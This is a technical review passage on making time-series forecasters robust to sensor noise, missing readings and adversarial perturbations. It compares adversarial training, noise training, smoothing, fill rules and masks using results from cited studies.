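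On CIFAR-10-C, whether adversarial training improved accuracy depended on the budget. Average accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at the usual budget of 8/255, and 82.7% at a budget of 1/255. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so these budgets are about 0.125 and 0.016 in standardised units. The forecasting examples above use a budget of 0.1, which is closer to the larger budget, the one that gave no benefit. This doesn't show that 0.1 is too large for sensor data, but it is a reason to test several budgets before concluding that transfer fails.

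Kireev and colleagues also trained models with a budget on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Their accuracies, in per cent, show that no single budget suits every corruption:

| Corruption | No attack | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
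| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

The benchmark's Gaussian noise has a length of 2.2 to 5.3, at least twenty times the training budget that worked best on average (0.1), so adversarial training can protect against changes much larger than those used in training. Accuracy on the fog and contrast corruptions falls even at the smallest budget. A general loss of accuracy can't explain this, because accuracy on brightened images fell only from 93.3% to 93.2%.

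A gradient penalty, which approximates adversarial training when the perturbation budget is small, raised accuracy under Gaussian noise to only 67.6%. The linear explanation, that adversarial training helps by shrinking weights and gradients, therefore accounts for only part of the gain from adversarial training.

Unlike adversarial training, noise training overfit to one perturbation size. A model trained only on images with noise of $\sigma=0.05$ did best near that noise level and worse on cleaner images. Adding noise to only half the training images, with a larger $\sigma$ of 0.1, largely solved the problem and raised average accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%. This is slightly above the best result for adversarial training, although the benchmark includes the kind of noise used in training.

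On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, adversarial training with a well-chosen budget raised average accuracy under corruption only from 47.5% to 48.4%, while adding noise to half the images raised it to 55.2%. The strong CIFAR-10 results may therefore be a poor guide even to larger photographs, let alone to sensor data.

### The frequency explanation

An image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and form its broad light and dark areas, while high-frequency waves form edges, texture and grain. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so a much larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than is the case for natural images. Fog and contrast changes act mainly at low frequencies.

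Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training and noise training both teach a classifier to ignore fast variation and rely more on slow variation. The model then copes better with noise, but anything that distorts the slow variation does more harm. They tested this in several ways:

- They added noise restricted to a band of frequencies, keeping its total size fixed. In the lowest band, the ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained or noise-trained models. At high frequencies, those two did far better.
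- They trained a model behind a filter that removed high frequencies, with no attacks or added noise. Its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog, much the same pattern as adversarial training.
- They ran PGD against both kinds of model. The perturbations that fooled the adversarially trained model had shifted towards low frequencies.

The explanation failed one test, however. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a classifier can learn to ignore high frequencies, but not low ones, without losing much accuracy, because natural images contain little at high frequencies.

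Recent studies support parts of the explanation. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that attacks harm ordinary models mainly through middle and high frequencies, and adversarially trained models through low and middle ones. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), classifiers that relied on low frequencies to recognise textures lost up to 70% of their accuracy in fog, and removing those frequencies improved accuracy by up to 40%. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), encouraging a classifier to use low frequencies reduced its accuracy in fog from 70.8% to 68.8%, but raised its average accuracy under corruption by 0.3%.

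But a preference for low frequencies does not seem to be enough to make a model resist attacks. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) biased classifiers towards chosen frequencies by training them partly on filtered images, and none resisted attacks better than the unfiltered baseline. The paper notes that filtering may produce too weak a bias. Still, the shift towards low frequencies could be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the source of its protection.

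Robustness also doesn't always carry over between corruptions that affect high frequencies. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), which uses "adversarial" to mean training on corrupted images, found that training on either noise or blur barely changed accuracy on images with the other.

### What carries over to forecasting

The frequency explanation is still a hypothesis for forecasting. Nobody appears to have tested it directly, for example by adding waves of different frequencies to the input window and comparing ordinary and adversarially trained forecasters.

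It is at least plausible that the image results carry over to forecasters, because time series, like natural images, have most of their energy at low frequencies. *Fre-CW* (2025), which designs attacks on forecasters, notes this imbalance and reports that forecasting models tend to neglect the weaker high-frequency features. That neglect could also limit the benefit of adversarial training, because a forecaster that already ignores most fast variation has less to gain from learning to ignore it. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies an image model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, so sensitivity may differ between forecasters too.

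If the hypothesis holds, adversarial training should help against noise but do little against constant offsets, frozen sensors and long gaps, and could even make forecasts worse in those cases. In a 96-hour window, about 82% of the energy of Gaussian noise lies in variation with a period shorter than 12 hours, which a model can smooth away without losing the daily cycle. A constant offset has no fast variation. A frozen sensor or a long gap removes a stretch of the daily curve, so the resulting error is also mostly slow.

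Filling scattered gaps with zero shrinks the readings on average, much like a loss of contrast, and also adds random variation. When 30% of standardised readings are missing, the random part makes up 70% of the expected squared change. The image results would suggest that adversarial training helps against the random part and hurts against the shrinkage. These effects could offset each other, which would fit the nearly identical results of Lin and colleagues on missing data, but their experiment did not separate the two.

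The benchmark by Windmann and colleagues does not settle the question either. Adversarial training helped on the two datasets where noise and similar distortions did the most harm, but those distortions include slow faults, such as drift and reduced amplitude, as well as noise and spikes.

The geometric argument of Ford and colleagues applies only partly to forecasting. A classifier's answer stays the same until a change to the input crosses the decision boundary, whereas a forecaster's output can move with every small change. The formula does apply to a linear forecaster if an error is defined as corrupted input raising the forecast by more than a fixed tolerance. For a single sensor with 96 readings and an error rate of 1%, typical noise is then about four times as large as the smallest change that causes an error, compared with 24 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Mean squared error has no such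 tolerance, so under that measure nothing corresponds exactly to moving the boundary further away.

Forecasting models also depend unusually heavily on the latest readings. On the air-quality and wind-power datasets used by Windmann and colleagues, repeating the last value matched or beat Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model, on clean data. Damage to that one reading can matter more than damage spread over the rest of the window, whatever its frequency. Smoothing also distorts the end of a window, because there are no later readings to average with. On a steady trend, the average of the last four hourly readings lags the latest one by an hour and a half.

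## Noise training and adversarial training in sequence models

Adding noise to half of the training data protected image models against noise at least as well as adversarial training did. If forecasters behave the same way, adversarial training is a poor choice against noisy sensors, because randomised training takes far less computation. Randomised training also looks better in the linear formulas, where its penalty on the weights matches the damage from noise. However, most experiments on sequence models instead test whether training on noise helps against attacks.

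### Noise in training and noise at prediction time

In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) tried two uses of noise on DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts one step at a time. At each step, DeepAR outputs a probability distribution, draws a value from it, and feeds that value back in as if it were a real reading. Repeating this to the end of the forecast horizon gives one possible future, and a hundred of these make up the forecast.

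Their version of randomised training multiplies every reading in the training data by $1+\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reading of zero therefore stays zero and rush-hour readings change the most, which isn't quite how noise from a cheap sensor behaves.

Randomised smoothing adds noise when the model makes a forecast and does not change the trained weights. To draw each of the hundred futures, it adds fresh noise to the input window and runs DeepAR. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 on three datasets and 0.1 on electricity consumption.

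The attack in these experiments is designed to distort the forecast for one chosen future step. The limit $\eta$ caps the relative size of the whole perturbation, $\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i/x_i)^2}$. Over 96 hours of context, $\eta=0.6$ allows every reading to change by about 6%. The table gives the error for the first forecast hour, calculated as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values.

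| Data and attack | Ordinary | Randomised training | Smoothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, clean | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Traffic, η = 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.359 | 0.412 | 0.356 |
| Traffic, η = 1.4 | 0.573 | 0.580 | 0.492 | 0.531 |
| Electricity, clean | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.065 |
| Electricity, η = 0.6 | 0.472 | 0.239 | 0.474 | 0.241 |
| Electricity, η = 1.4 | 0.559 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.521 |

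Noise training helps against moderate attacks. At $\eta=0.6$ it cut degradation from 6.6 to 3.5 on electricity and from 3.2 to 2.4 on traffic, with almost no change in clean error. The benefit shrinks as the attack becomes larger than the training noise, which has a typical relative length of $0.1\sqrt{96}\approx0.98$. On the M4-Daily dataset, noise training raised the error in the last forecast step from 0.442 to 0.493 under the strongest attack.

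Smoothing was less useful. On traffic it raised the clean error by a third and helped only against stronger attacks, and on electricity it made almost no difference under attack. This may be because smoothing doesn't change a linear forecaster's average forecast, however vulnerable the forecaster is, since $w\cdot(x+\zeta)$ averages to $w\cdot x$ over the added noise. Any protection has to come from the model's nonlinearity, and noise of 10% may be too small for the nonlinearity to have much effect.

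Randomised training also reduced error on clean data over the full horizon, from 0.131 to 0.127 on traffic and from 0.075 to 0.067 on electricity. Input noise may not explain all of the improvement, because the noise reached the targets too. DeepAR's training windows slide along the series, so a reading that is an input in one window is a target in another. Bishop's analysis of noise as a gradient penalty covers only noise on the inputs.

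A second test more closely resembles an ordinary data fault. Yoon and colleagues appended one new reading, multiplied it by some factor, and measured how much the forecasts changed from those made before it arrived. With a factor of two, the forecasts on M4-Daily changed by 26.9% under ordinary training and 9.7% under randomised training. With a factor of 0.1, the forecasts on the traffic dataset changed by 14.1% and 10.2% respectively. Because the test measures stability rather than accuracy, a model that ignored every new reading would get a perfect score.

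Yoon and colleagues did not train a model adversarially, nor did they measure accuracy with random noise across the whole window.

### An attacker that learns what noise to add

Liu and colleagues compared noise training with a form of adversarial training. They used DeepVAR, a multivariate relative of DeepAR, to forecast ten series together. Their attack is designed to worsen the forecasts of one or two series by altering only the others.

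The adversarial defence, called mini-max, uses a small generator instead of PGD to perturb the series. For each series, the generator learns a mean and a spread for the perturbation and a probability of leaving the series untouched, then draws the perturbation at random. Training alternates between updating the generator to increase the forecaster's squared error and updating the forecaster to fit the true future despite the perturbation. The forecaster therefore trains on random noise whose distribution is learned to increase its error, which puts the method somewhere between randomised training and PGD.

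The next table shows weighted quantile loss under a PGD-based attack that could alter all the other series. This loss measures error across the whole forecast distribution, and lower is better. The smoothed model was also trained on noise.

| | Ordinary | Noise training | Noise training and smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, clean | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, attacked | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
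| Traffic, degradation | 2.03 | 2.58 | 2.77 | 1.07 |
| Electricity, clean | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity, attacked | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Electricity, degradation | 2.90 | 3.68 | 3.83 | 3.48 |

On the traffic dataset, mini-max training almost eliminated the effect of the attack. Noise training produced a much better forecaster on clean data, but the attack reduced its accuracy by a larger proportion than it did the undefended model's. On the electricity dataset, mini-max training had the lowest loss both with and without the attack, but the attack degraded performance more under all three defences than it did for the undefended model.

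The results were less consistent when the attacker drew its perturbations at random from a learned distribution. When it could alter only one electricity series, every defence gave a higher loss than the ordinary model's 0.436, with 0.494 for mini-max training and 0.592 for noise training. When it could alter all nine, mini-max training gave a much lower loss than the ordinary model, 0.647 against 1.032.

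So adversarial training can protect a forecaster against strong attacks where noise training doesn't. But these comparisons all use perturbations designed to harm the forecast, so they aren't evidence that adversarial training protects better against random noise.

Liu and colleagues prove that a perturbation of Euclidean length $\|\delta\|$ changes the smoothed forecast's cumulative probabilities by at most $\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|/\sigma$, where $d$ is the number of series. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only for tiny perturbations. With ten series of 96 readings each and $\sigma=0.5$, changing every reading by about 0.005 is enough to bring the bound to 1.

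### Two comparisons closer to random noise

*Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* (Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali, 2022) compares random and adversarial training data more directly. The researchers trained small neural networks to supply forecasts to a controller. One network trained on extra copies of the data with Gaussian noise added, and another trained on the same number of extra examples from an adversary, a neural network that altered past readings. There was no fixed limit on the size of the adversary's changes, but larger changes incurred a larger penalty.

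One experiment used a synthetic series driven by random shocks, whose variance was five times as large in the test data as in the training data. The adversarially trained forecaster did 50.81% better than the noise-trained one. The other experiment used lane changes recorded in a driving simulator. The forecasters were trained on speeds up to 35 metres per second and tested on higher speeds, and the adversarially trained one did 30.14% better. On test data that resembled the training data, the noise-trained forecaster was slightly better.

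The synthetic result looks like strong evidence for transfer to noise, but there are three problems with reading it that way:

- The extra randomness belongs to the series itself and carries on into the future being forecast. Sensor noise corrupts the record and leaves the true future unchanged.
- The added training noise had a variance of 1 in both experiments, while the synthetic training series had shocks with a variance of 0.01. The noise was thus ten times the size of the shocks, which may have been far too much, and Agarwal and colleagues report no other level.
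- The percentages refer to a combined cost, which adds forecast error to the extra expense that a wrong forecast causes the controller.

*Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) includes Gaussian noise on the inputs, but it studies classification, where the model labels a recording, rather than forecasting. The paper proposes a method called RO-TS, which trains on worst-case perturbations, as ordinary adversarial training does, but measures their size differently. RO-TS treats two signals as close if they match well after parts of them are stretched or compressed in time, so a heartbeat that arrives slightly late counts as nearly unchanged.

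Belkhouja and colleagues tested convolutional networks on datasets that included heart recordings and movement data, adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. RO-TS usually kept accuracy higher than adversarial training with PGD or the fast gradient sign method. When they replaced RO-TS's stretchable distance with Euclidean distance, robustness was significantly worse on three datasets and about the same on two others. The distance used to limit attacks during training can therefore affect protection against random noise, so poor results with PGD may not apply to other kinds of adversarial training.

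RO-TS also beat stability training on most datasets. Stability training penalises a model for changing its output when noise is added to the input, so it is related to randomised training. However, the noise used in stability training had a fixed standard deviation of 0.04, so the comparison doesn't show that RO-TS would beat training with noise matched to the test noise.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of a state-space forecaster

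These studies all date from 2022. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) examines SpaceTime, a forecaster that stores information about past readings in a vector called the state. At every step, the model multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds the contribution of the new reading.

Anand and Pappas first trained SpaceTime normally. They then used PGD to perturb some of the training windows and fine-tuned the model on those windows, with the true future values as targets. Their main attack stops just before a detector tuned to give few false alarms would flag the input, rather than at a fixed limit on perturbation size. The table shows mean absolute error on three datasets before and after fine-tuning, in each dataset's own units.

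| | Clean: before | Clean: after | Attacked: before | Attacked: after | Degradation: before | Degradation: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 | 0.01274 | 0.06922 | 0.06549 | 5.74 | 5.14 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Error under attack fell on all three datasets after fine-tuning. Anand and Pappas present this as improved robustness, but only the traffic result supports that. On river flow, the attack added 1.44 to the error before fine-tuning and 2.75 afterwards, so the model became more accurate but also more sensitive to the attack. On births, the attack barely changed the error either before or after fine-tuning.

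Anand and Pappas attribute the gains on clean data to reduced overfitting, which is plausible, but the fine-tuned models also had more training. Fine-tuning a model on clean data for the same number of extra updates would separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

The births model was not robust, either. A far simpler attack than PGD, which rescales the whole input window by a factor estimated from the data, raised its error to 922, compared with 379.5 for PGD against the same type of detector. A miscalibrated sensor can also rescale a whole window, so this weakness matters outside security. Anand and Pappas ran the rescaling attack only on models without adversarial fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether this training would have helped.

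They did not test random noise at all. Part of their mathematics carries over to it, though. Without its nonlinear layers, SpaceTime reduces to a matrix $H$ that turns the input window into the forecast. The worst perturbation of length 1 moves the forecast by $s_1$, the largest singular value of $H$. Each singular value measures how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in one particular direction. Gaussian noise spreads over all directions, so its expected squared effect is

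$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\sigma Hz\|_2^2=\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2$$

SpaceTime used 84 past readings to forecast 12 steps, so $H$ has at most 12 singular values above zero. The squared effect of noise is at most $12\sigma^2s_1^2$. An attack with the same length as typical noise, $\sigma\sqrt{84}$, can have a squared effect of $84\sigma^2s_1^2$, at least seven times as much. Adversarial training that reduces $s_1$ lowers the upper bound on the effect of noise, but the actual effect depends on all twelve values, and the other eleven could stay the same or grow.

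A model's stability affects how much both adversarial attacks and random noise harm its forecasts. If the matrix $H$ that updates the state tends to enlarge it, an error in an early reading grows with every later step. In a simplified linear version of the model, Anand and Pappas found that the error under attack increased steadily with the length of the input window and with the forecast horizon. $H$ also governs the response to noise, so an unstable model would amplify noise in old readings too.

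### The same reading in many windows

A forecaster that runs every hour on the last 96 hours of data uses each reading in 96 successive forecasts. Standard attacks such as PGD treat each window as a separate example, so they may raise Monday's 8 a.m. reading in one window and lower it in the next. A real sensor fault can't do this, because once the sensor has recorded a noisy value, every window that covers that hour contains the same value.

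Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, designed an attack that respects this constraint by keeping one perturbation per reading. At each step, the attack adds up the error gradients from all the windows that contain the reading and moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the windows' combined error. It limits the perturbation to 10% of the reading's value.

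For comparison, Su and colleagues made ordinary attacks consistent by randomly choosing one of the conflicting perturbations for each reading. The table shows the average increase in squared error across four forecasting models when the attacker had full access to the model.

| Dataset | PGD, made consistent | Attack designed to be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| Electricity | 5.4% | 25.7% |
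| Traffic | 1.9% | 9.5% |

On the traffic data, the PGD attack pieced together from different windows even reduced the error of one model, SegRNN, from 0.694 to 0.688. PGD is strong because it coordinates its changes to different readings, and combining changes from separate windows destroys much of that coordination. The combined changes probably act more like random noise.

How much an attack weakens when it must be consistent across windows depends on the model. Forecaster C from the linear examples extends the line through the last two readings, with weights of −1 and 2. If an attacker can alter each window separately, it can raise every forecast by $3\varepsilon$ by lowering the second-last reading and raising the last. In a consistent series, the last reading of one window becomes the second-last of the next, so the attacker can't raise it in one and lower it in the other. Over a long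 run, it can raise the forecasts by only $\varepsilon$ on average, the same as a constant sensor offset of $\varepsilon$ would. In general, for a forecaster with weights $w$, the average push falls from $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ to $\varepsilon|\sum_i w_i|$. These are equal for forecasters A and B, whose weights are all zero or positive, so consistency doesn't protect them.

The constraint doesn't protect C against random noise. Noise still adds $5\sigma^2$ to C's average squared error, the same as if every window had its own fresh noise. Bad forecasts tend to occur in succession, though, because each noisy reading affects a run of forecasts.

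Training on consistent attacks could give less protection against random noise than training on ordinary PGD attacks, even though consistent attacks are more realistic. It can penalise large weights of opposite sign less, and those are the weights that make C so sensitive to noise. Su and colleagues designed their method for attack and did not use it to train forecasters, so this remains a prediction from the linear case.

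## Why missing data is a different problem

When a reading is missing, a forecaster receives a value chosen by the fill rule. That value often differs from the true reading by many times the budget $\varepsilon$, and even a well-chosen value can't recover the information the sensor failed to record.

### What the fill rule puts in the gap

Suppose the true occupancy at the lane sensor on a weekday morning is as follows, in standardised units:

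| 5 a.m. | 6 a.m. | 7 a.m. | 8 a.m. | 9 a.m. | 10 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The peak of 1.5 corresponds to an occupancy of 12%. The next table shows the value that each of five fill rules would give for 8 a.m., first if only that reading is missing and then if all the readings from 7 to 9 a.m. are missing. Errors are shown as multiples of a budget of 0.1.

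| Fill rule | Value, 8 a.m. missing | Error | Value, 7–9 a.m. missing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in raw units | −1.5 | 30ε | −1.5 | 30ε |
| Zero in standardised units (the mean) | 0 | 15ε | 0 | 15ε |
| Last value | 1.1 | 4ε | 0.1 | 14ε |
| Last value, decaying to the mean | 0.90 | 6ε | 0.07 | 14ε |
| Usual weekday value at 8 a.m. | 1.2 | 3ε | 1.2 | 3ε |

*Merlin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that most datasets, including the traffic dataset PEMS04, typically treat missing values as zeros. In raw units, a zero is twice as far from the peak as the mean is. The zeros create sudden drops and flat lines in the series, which forecasters easily learn instead of the real pattern.

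Repeating the last value works well for one missing hour on a smooth curve, but it fails when the gap also covers the climb to the peak. The decaying rule trusts the last value less as the gap grows. Tang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Modeling of Local and Global Temporal Dynamics for Multivariate Time Series*, write it as

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\, x_{\text{last}} + (1-\gamma)\,\bar{x}, \qquad \gamma = \exp\!\big(-\max(0,\, w\delta + b)\big)$$

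where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the earlier readings, $\delta$ is the number of steps since the last recorded one, and the model learns $w$ and $b$. The table uses $w=0.2$, $b=0$ and a mean of zero. In the longer gap this rule does no better than repeating the last value, because neither the last value nor the mean contains any trace of the peak.

The last row of the table is a very simple learned fill, based on previous weeks. LGnet, the forecaster that Tang and colleagues propose, has a more elaborate fill. It stores typical patterns learned from the whole dataset, compares them with its local estimates for the missing reading, and blends in the patterns that match best. In air-pollution data from Beijing, for example, a gap hides an entire peak at one station, but other stations have similar patterns. The paper also uses the term "adversarial training", but there it means that a second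 network learns to distinguish LGnet's forecasts from real data while LGnet learns to make this harder, and the inputs aren't perturbed.

### Distortion and lost information

A missing reading can harm a forecast in two ways. The value filled in for it can be wrong and distort the forecast. And however good the fill is, the input window contains less information about the future than it would with the real reading.

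Let $x$ be the complete window, $x_{\text{obs}}$ the readings that the sensor did record, and $f$ the forecast from the filled window. If gaps occur independently of the data, the expected squared error is the sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)}_{\text{unpredictable anyway}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\,\big|\,x_{\text{obs}}\big)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_{\text{obs}}]-f)^2\big]}_{\text{distortion}}$$

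The forecaster appears only in the distortion term. The lost information depends on how well the recorded readings can replace the missing ones.

Suppose the best forecast of the evening rush hour is 0.8 times the 8 a.m. reading. On weekdays that reading averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other readings explain none of that variation. The table compares forecasters that give the 8 a.m. reading different weights, each adding the constant that works best on complete data. The errors exclude the part of the evening rush hour that is unpredictable even with the best forecast.

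| Weight on the 8 a.m. reading | Added error, reading recorded | Distortion, reading set to zero | Lost information | Added error, reading set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 1.08 |
| 0.63 (adversarial training, ε = 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The weight of 0.63 minimises the worst-case error if the evening reading itself varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 0.5. It cuts distortion by more than a third, with almost no loss of accuracy on complete data. But this example favours adversarial training, because the added constant supplies the usual level of the peak. If nothing compensates for a smaller weight, shrinking the weight can increase the damage, as in the zero-fill formula for forecaster A.

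Only another source can reduce the 0.16 of lost information, whatever weight the model uses. If a sensor in the neighbouring lane narrowed the unexplained standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25, the lost information would fall to 0.04. Adversarial training with a small budget doesn't push a model to learn such substitutions, because the attack leaves the peak almost intact. A reading of 1.5 stays between 1.4 and 1.6, so the model can always get the peak's height from the reading itself.

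A sensor's usual values also can't show some events, such as accidents. If an accident had pushed the missing 8 a.m. reading to 3.0, filling the gap with the usual weekday value would give an error 18 times the budget. Only other sensors, or readings from before and after the gap, could show the traffic jam.

### When the gap depends on the reading

Whether a fill rule is right even on average depends on why the readings are missing. Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, adapt the standard statistical definitions to graph neural networks. In forecasting, examples of the three cases would be:

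- **Missing completely at random:** a radio link drops packets regardless of what the sensor measured.
- **Missing at random:** the chance of a gap depends only on recorded information. Maintenance crews might disconnect sensors at night, and the time of day is known.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, as when a flood sweeps away a river gauge.

Suppose standardised river levels follow a normal distribution, so their mean is zero. If the gauge fails at random, filling the gaps with zero produces errors in both directions that average out. If the gauge fails whenever the level exceeds 1, about 16% of readings are missing and their average is 1.53. Zero is then always too low, on average by about 15 times a perturbation budget of 0.1. If engineers calculate the mean from the recorded levels alone, they fill the gaps with −0.29, which is even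 further off.

The gap is now evidence of high water. A forecaster whose input shows that the gauge has stopped reporting can learn to raise its forecast, whereas one that receives only a zero will tend to lower it. Ferrini and colleagues prove that the pattern of gaps adds no information about the target if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded inputs. If that chance depends on the missing values, a method that ignores the pattern may discard useful information.

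### Telling the model what is missing

In the evening rush-hour example, a forecaster with a mask showing which readings are real can give the 8 a.m. reading its full weight of 0.8 when it is present and forecast 0.96 when it is missing. This removes the distortion without adding error on complete data, which no single weight in the table does. The mask does not recover the information lost with the missing reading.

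Ferrini and colleagues tested masks on graph networks that classify nodes, such as sensors, instead of forecasting. Their method, GNNmim, sets missing inputs to zero and adds the mask to each node's inputs. The table gives F1 scores averaged over a range of missing rates. F1 measures classification accuracy, and a perfect score is 1.

| Data and pattern of gaps | Zero | Mean | Zero with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
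| Air sensors, random | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Air sensors, mostly informative measurements | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Air sensors, mostly high values | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Electrical sensors, random | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Electrical sensors, mostly informative measurements | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Electrical sensors, mostly high values | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

On the electrical data, the mask helped almost as much with random gaps as with gaps that depended on the values, so most of its benefit there probably comes from distinguishing placeholders from real readings rather than from any information in the gaps. FairAC, a more specialised method, beat the mask on four of the five gap patterns tested on the electrical data but did clearly worse on the air data.

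The mask also helped with gaps that occurred naturally. In a database of clinical trials with 24% of values missing, where gaps were filled with the mean, adding a mask cut the error from 0.424 to 0.375 when predicting a trial site's success rate. In a database with almost no missing values, the mask made no real difference.

However, a mask doesn't make a model robust to every kind of gap. Ferrini and colleagues trained models on data with half the values missing, mostly high ones, then tested them on data with only a quarter missing, at random. In most cases the models did worse than they did on test data with the same kind of gaps as the training data. A forecasting model trained on random gaps might therefore be poorly prepared for a gauge that fails during floods.

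The choice of dataset can hide all these differences. On popular graph benchmarks whose inputs are about 90% to 99% zeros, every method looked robust until roughly 85% to 90% of the values were missing. For inputs that are either 0 or 1, Ferrini and colleagues prove that removing values at random at a rate $\mu$ loses at most $\mu\,h_2(s)$ bits of information per input, where $s$ is the expected share of zeros and $h_2$ is the binary entropy function. At a missing rate of 30%, this limit is 0.3 bits if half the inputs are zeros, but only 0.024 bits if 99% are. Forecasting tests could mislead in the same way if they used data from a rain gauge that usually records zero.

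### Training with simulated gaps

A model needs gaps in its training data to learn what to do when the mask marks a reading as missing. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) combines a mask with training gaps for a surgical robot whose force sensor has eight channels on four optical fibres. The method fills missing channels with their means. During training, it removes channels both individually and in pairs, because one broken fibre disables two channels.

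Merlin, the method of Yu and colleagues, trains forecasters on gaps without a mask. Its main base model, STID, is a small network that receives 12 readings along with learned codes for the sensor, the time of day and the day of the week, and forecasts the next 12 readings. One copy, the teacher, trains on complete data. A second copy, the student, trains on the same windows with 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the readings set to zero. The student learns to do three things:

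- forecast the true future;
- match the teacher's forecasts and internal representation, even though the teacher has the complete window;
- produce similar representations of the same moment under different gaps, and dissimilar representations of different moments.

The table shows mean absolute error on two traffic datasets when the missing rate varied over the test period.

| Training | PEMS04 | METR-LA |
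|---|---|---|
| STID, complete data only | 31.27 | 4.06 |
| STID, simulated gaps | 25.64 | 3.73 |
| STID, one model per missing rate | 24.52 | 3.61 |
| Learned fill followed by STID | 24.03 | 3.55 |
| Merlin | 21.18 | 3.41 |

Training on data with gaps accounts for about half of Merlin's improvement over training on complete data. The rest comes from the teacher and from aligning the representations. Merlin's teacher needs complete training data, but small gaps do little harm. With 5% of the training data missing, Merlin's error on METR-LA at a 90% missing rate rose only from 3.65 to 3.69.

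Ordinary STID also shows that information from other times can replace lost readings. On PEMS04, its error was only 19% higher with 90% of readings missing than with 25% missing. If readings drop out independently at the 90% rate, a sensor has no recorded reading in its window 28% of the time. STID can then use only what is normal for that sensor at that hour, which works for typical traffic but can't reveal an accident.

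Windmann and colleagues also found that training on simulated faults beat PGD on their road-traffic dataset, where gaps and frozen sensors did the most harm.

### Learning to repair faulty inputs

A model can also learn to repair damaged windows before it learns the actual task. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025), in *From Faults to Features*, did this with data from a racing car, using one-second windows of 20 readings from each of 11 sensors. Their method works as follows:

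1. Damage about 10% of the readings, in blocks that on average last as long as the window.
2. In a third of the examples, replace the chosen readings with the sensor's mean. In another third, add a constant offset of up to three standard deviations. In the rest, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.
3. Train a transformer to reconstruct the original values of the damaged readings.
4. Freeze the transformer and train a small network on its output to estimate the car's sideways velocity.

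Many blocks cover a sensor's entire window, so the transformer can't rely on interpolating between neighbouring readings. It has to learn how the sensors relate to one another, and a model needs those relationships to make up for lost information.

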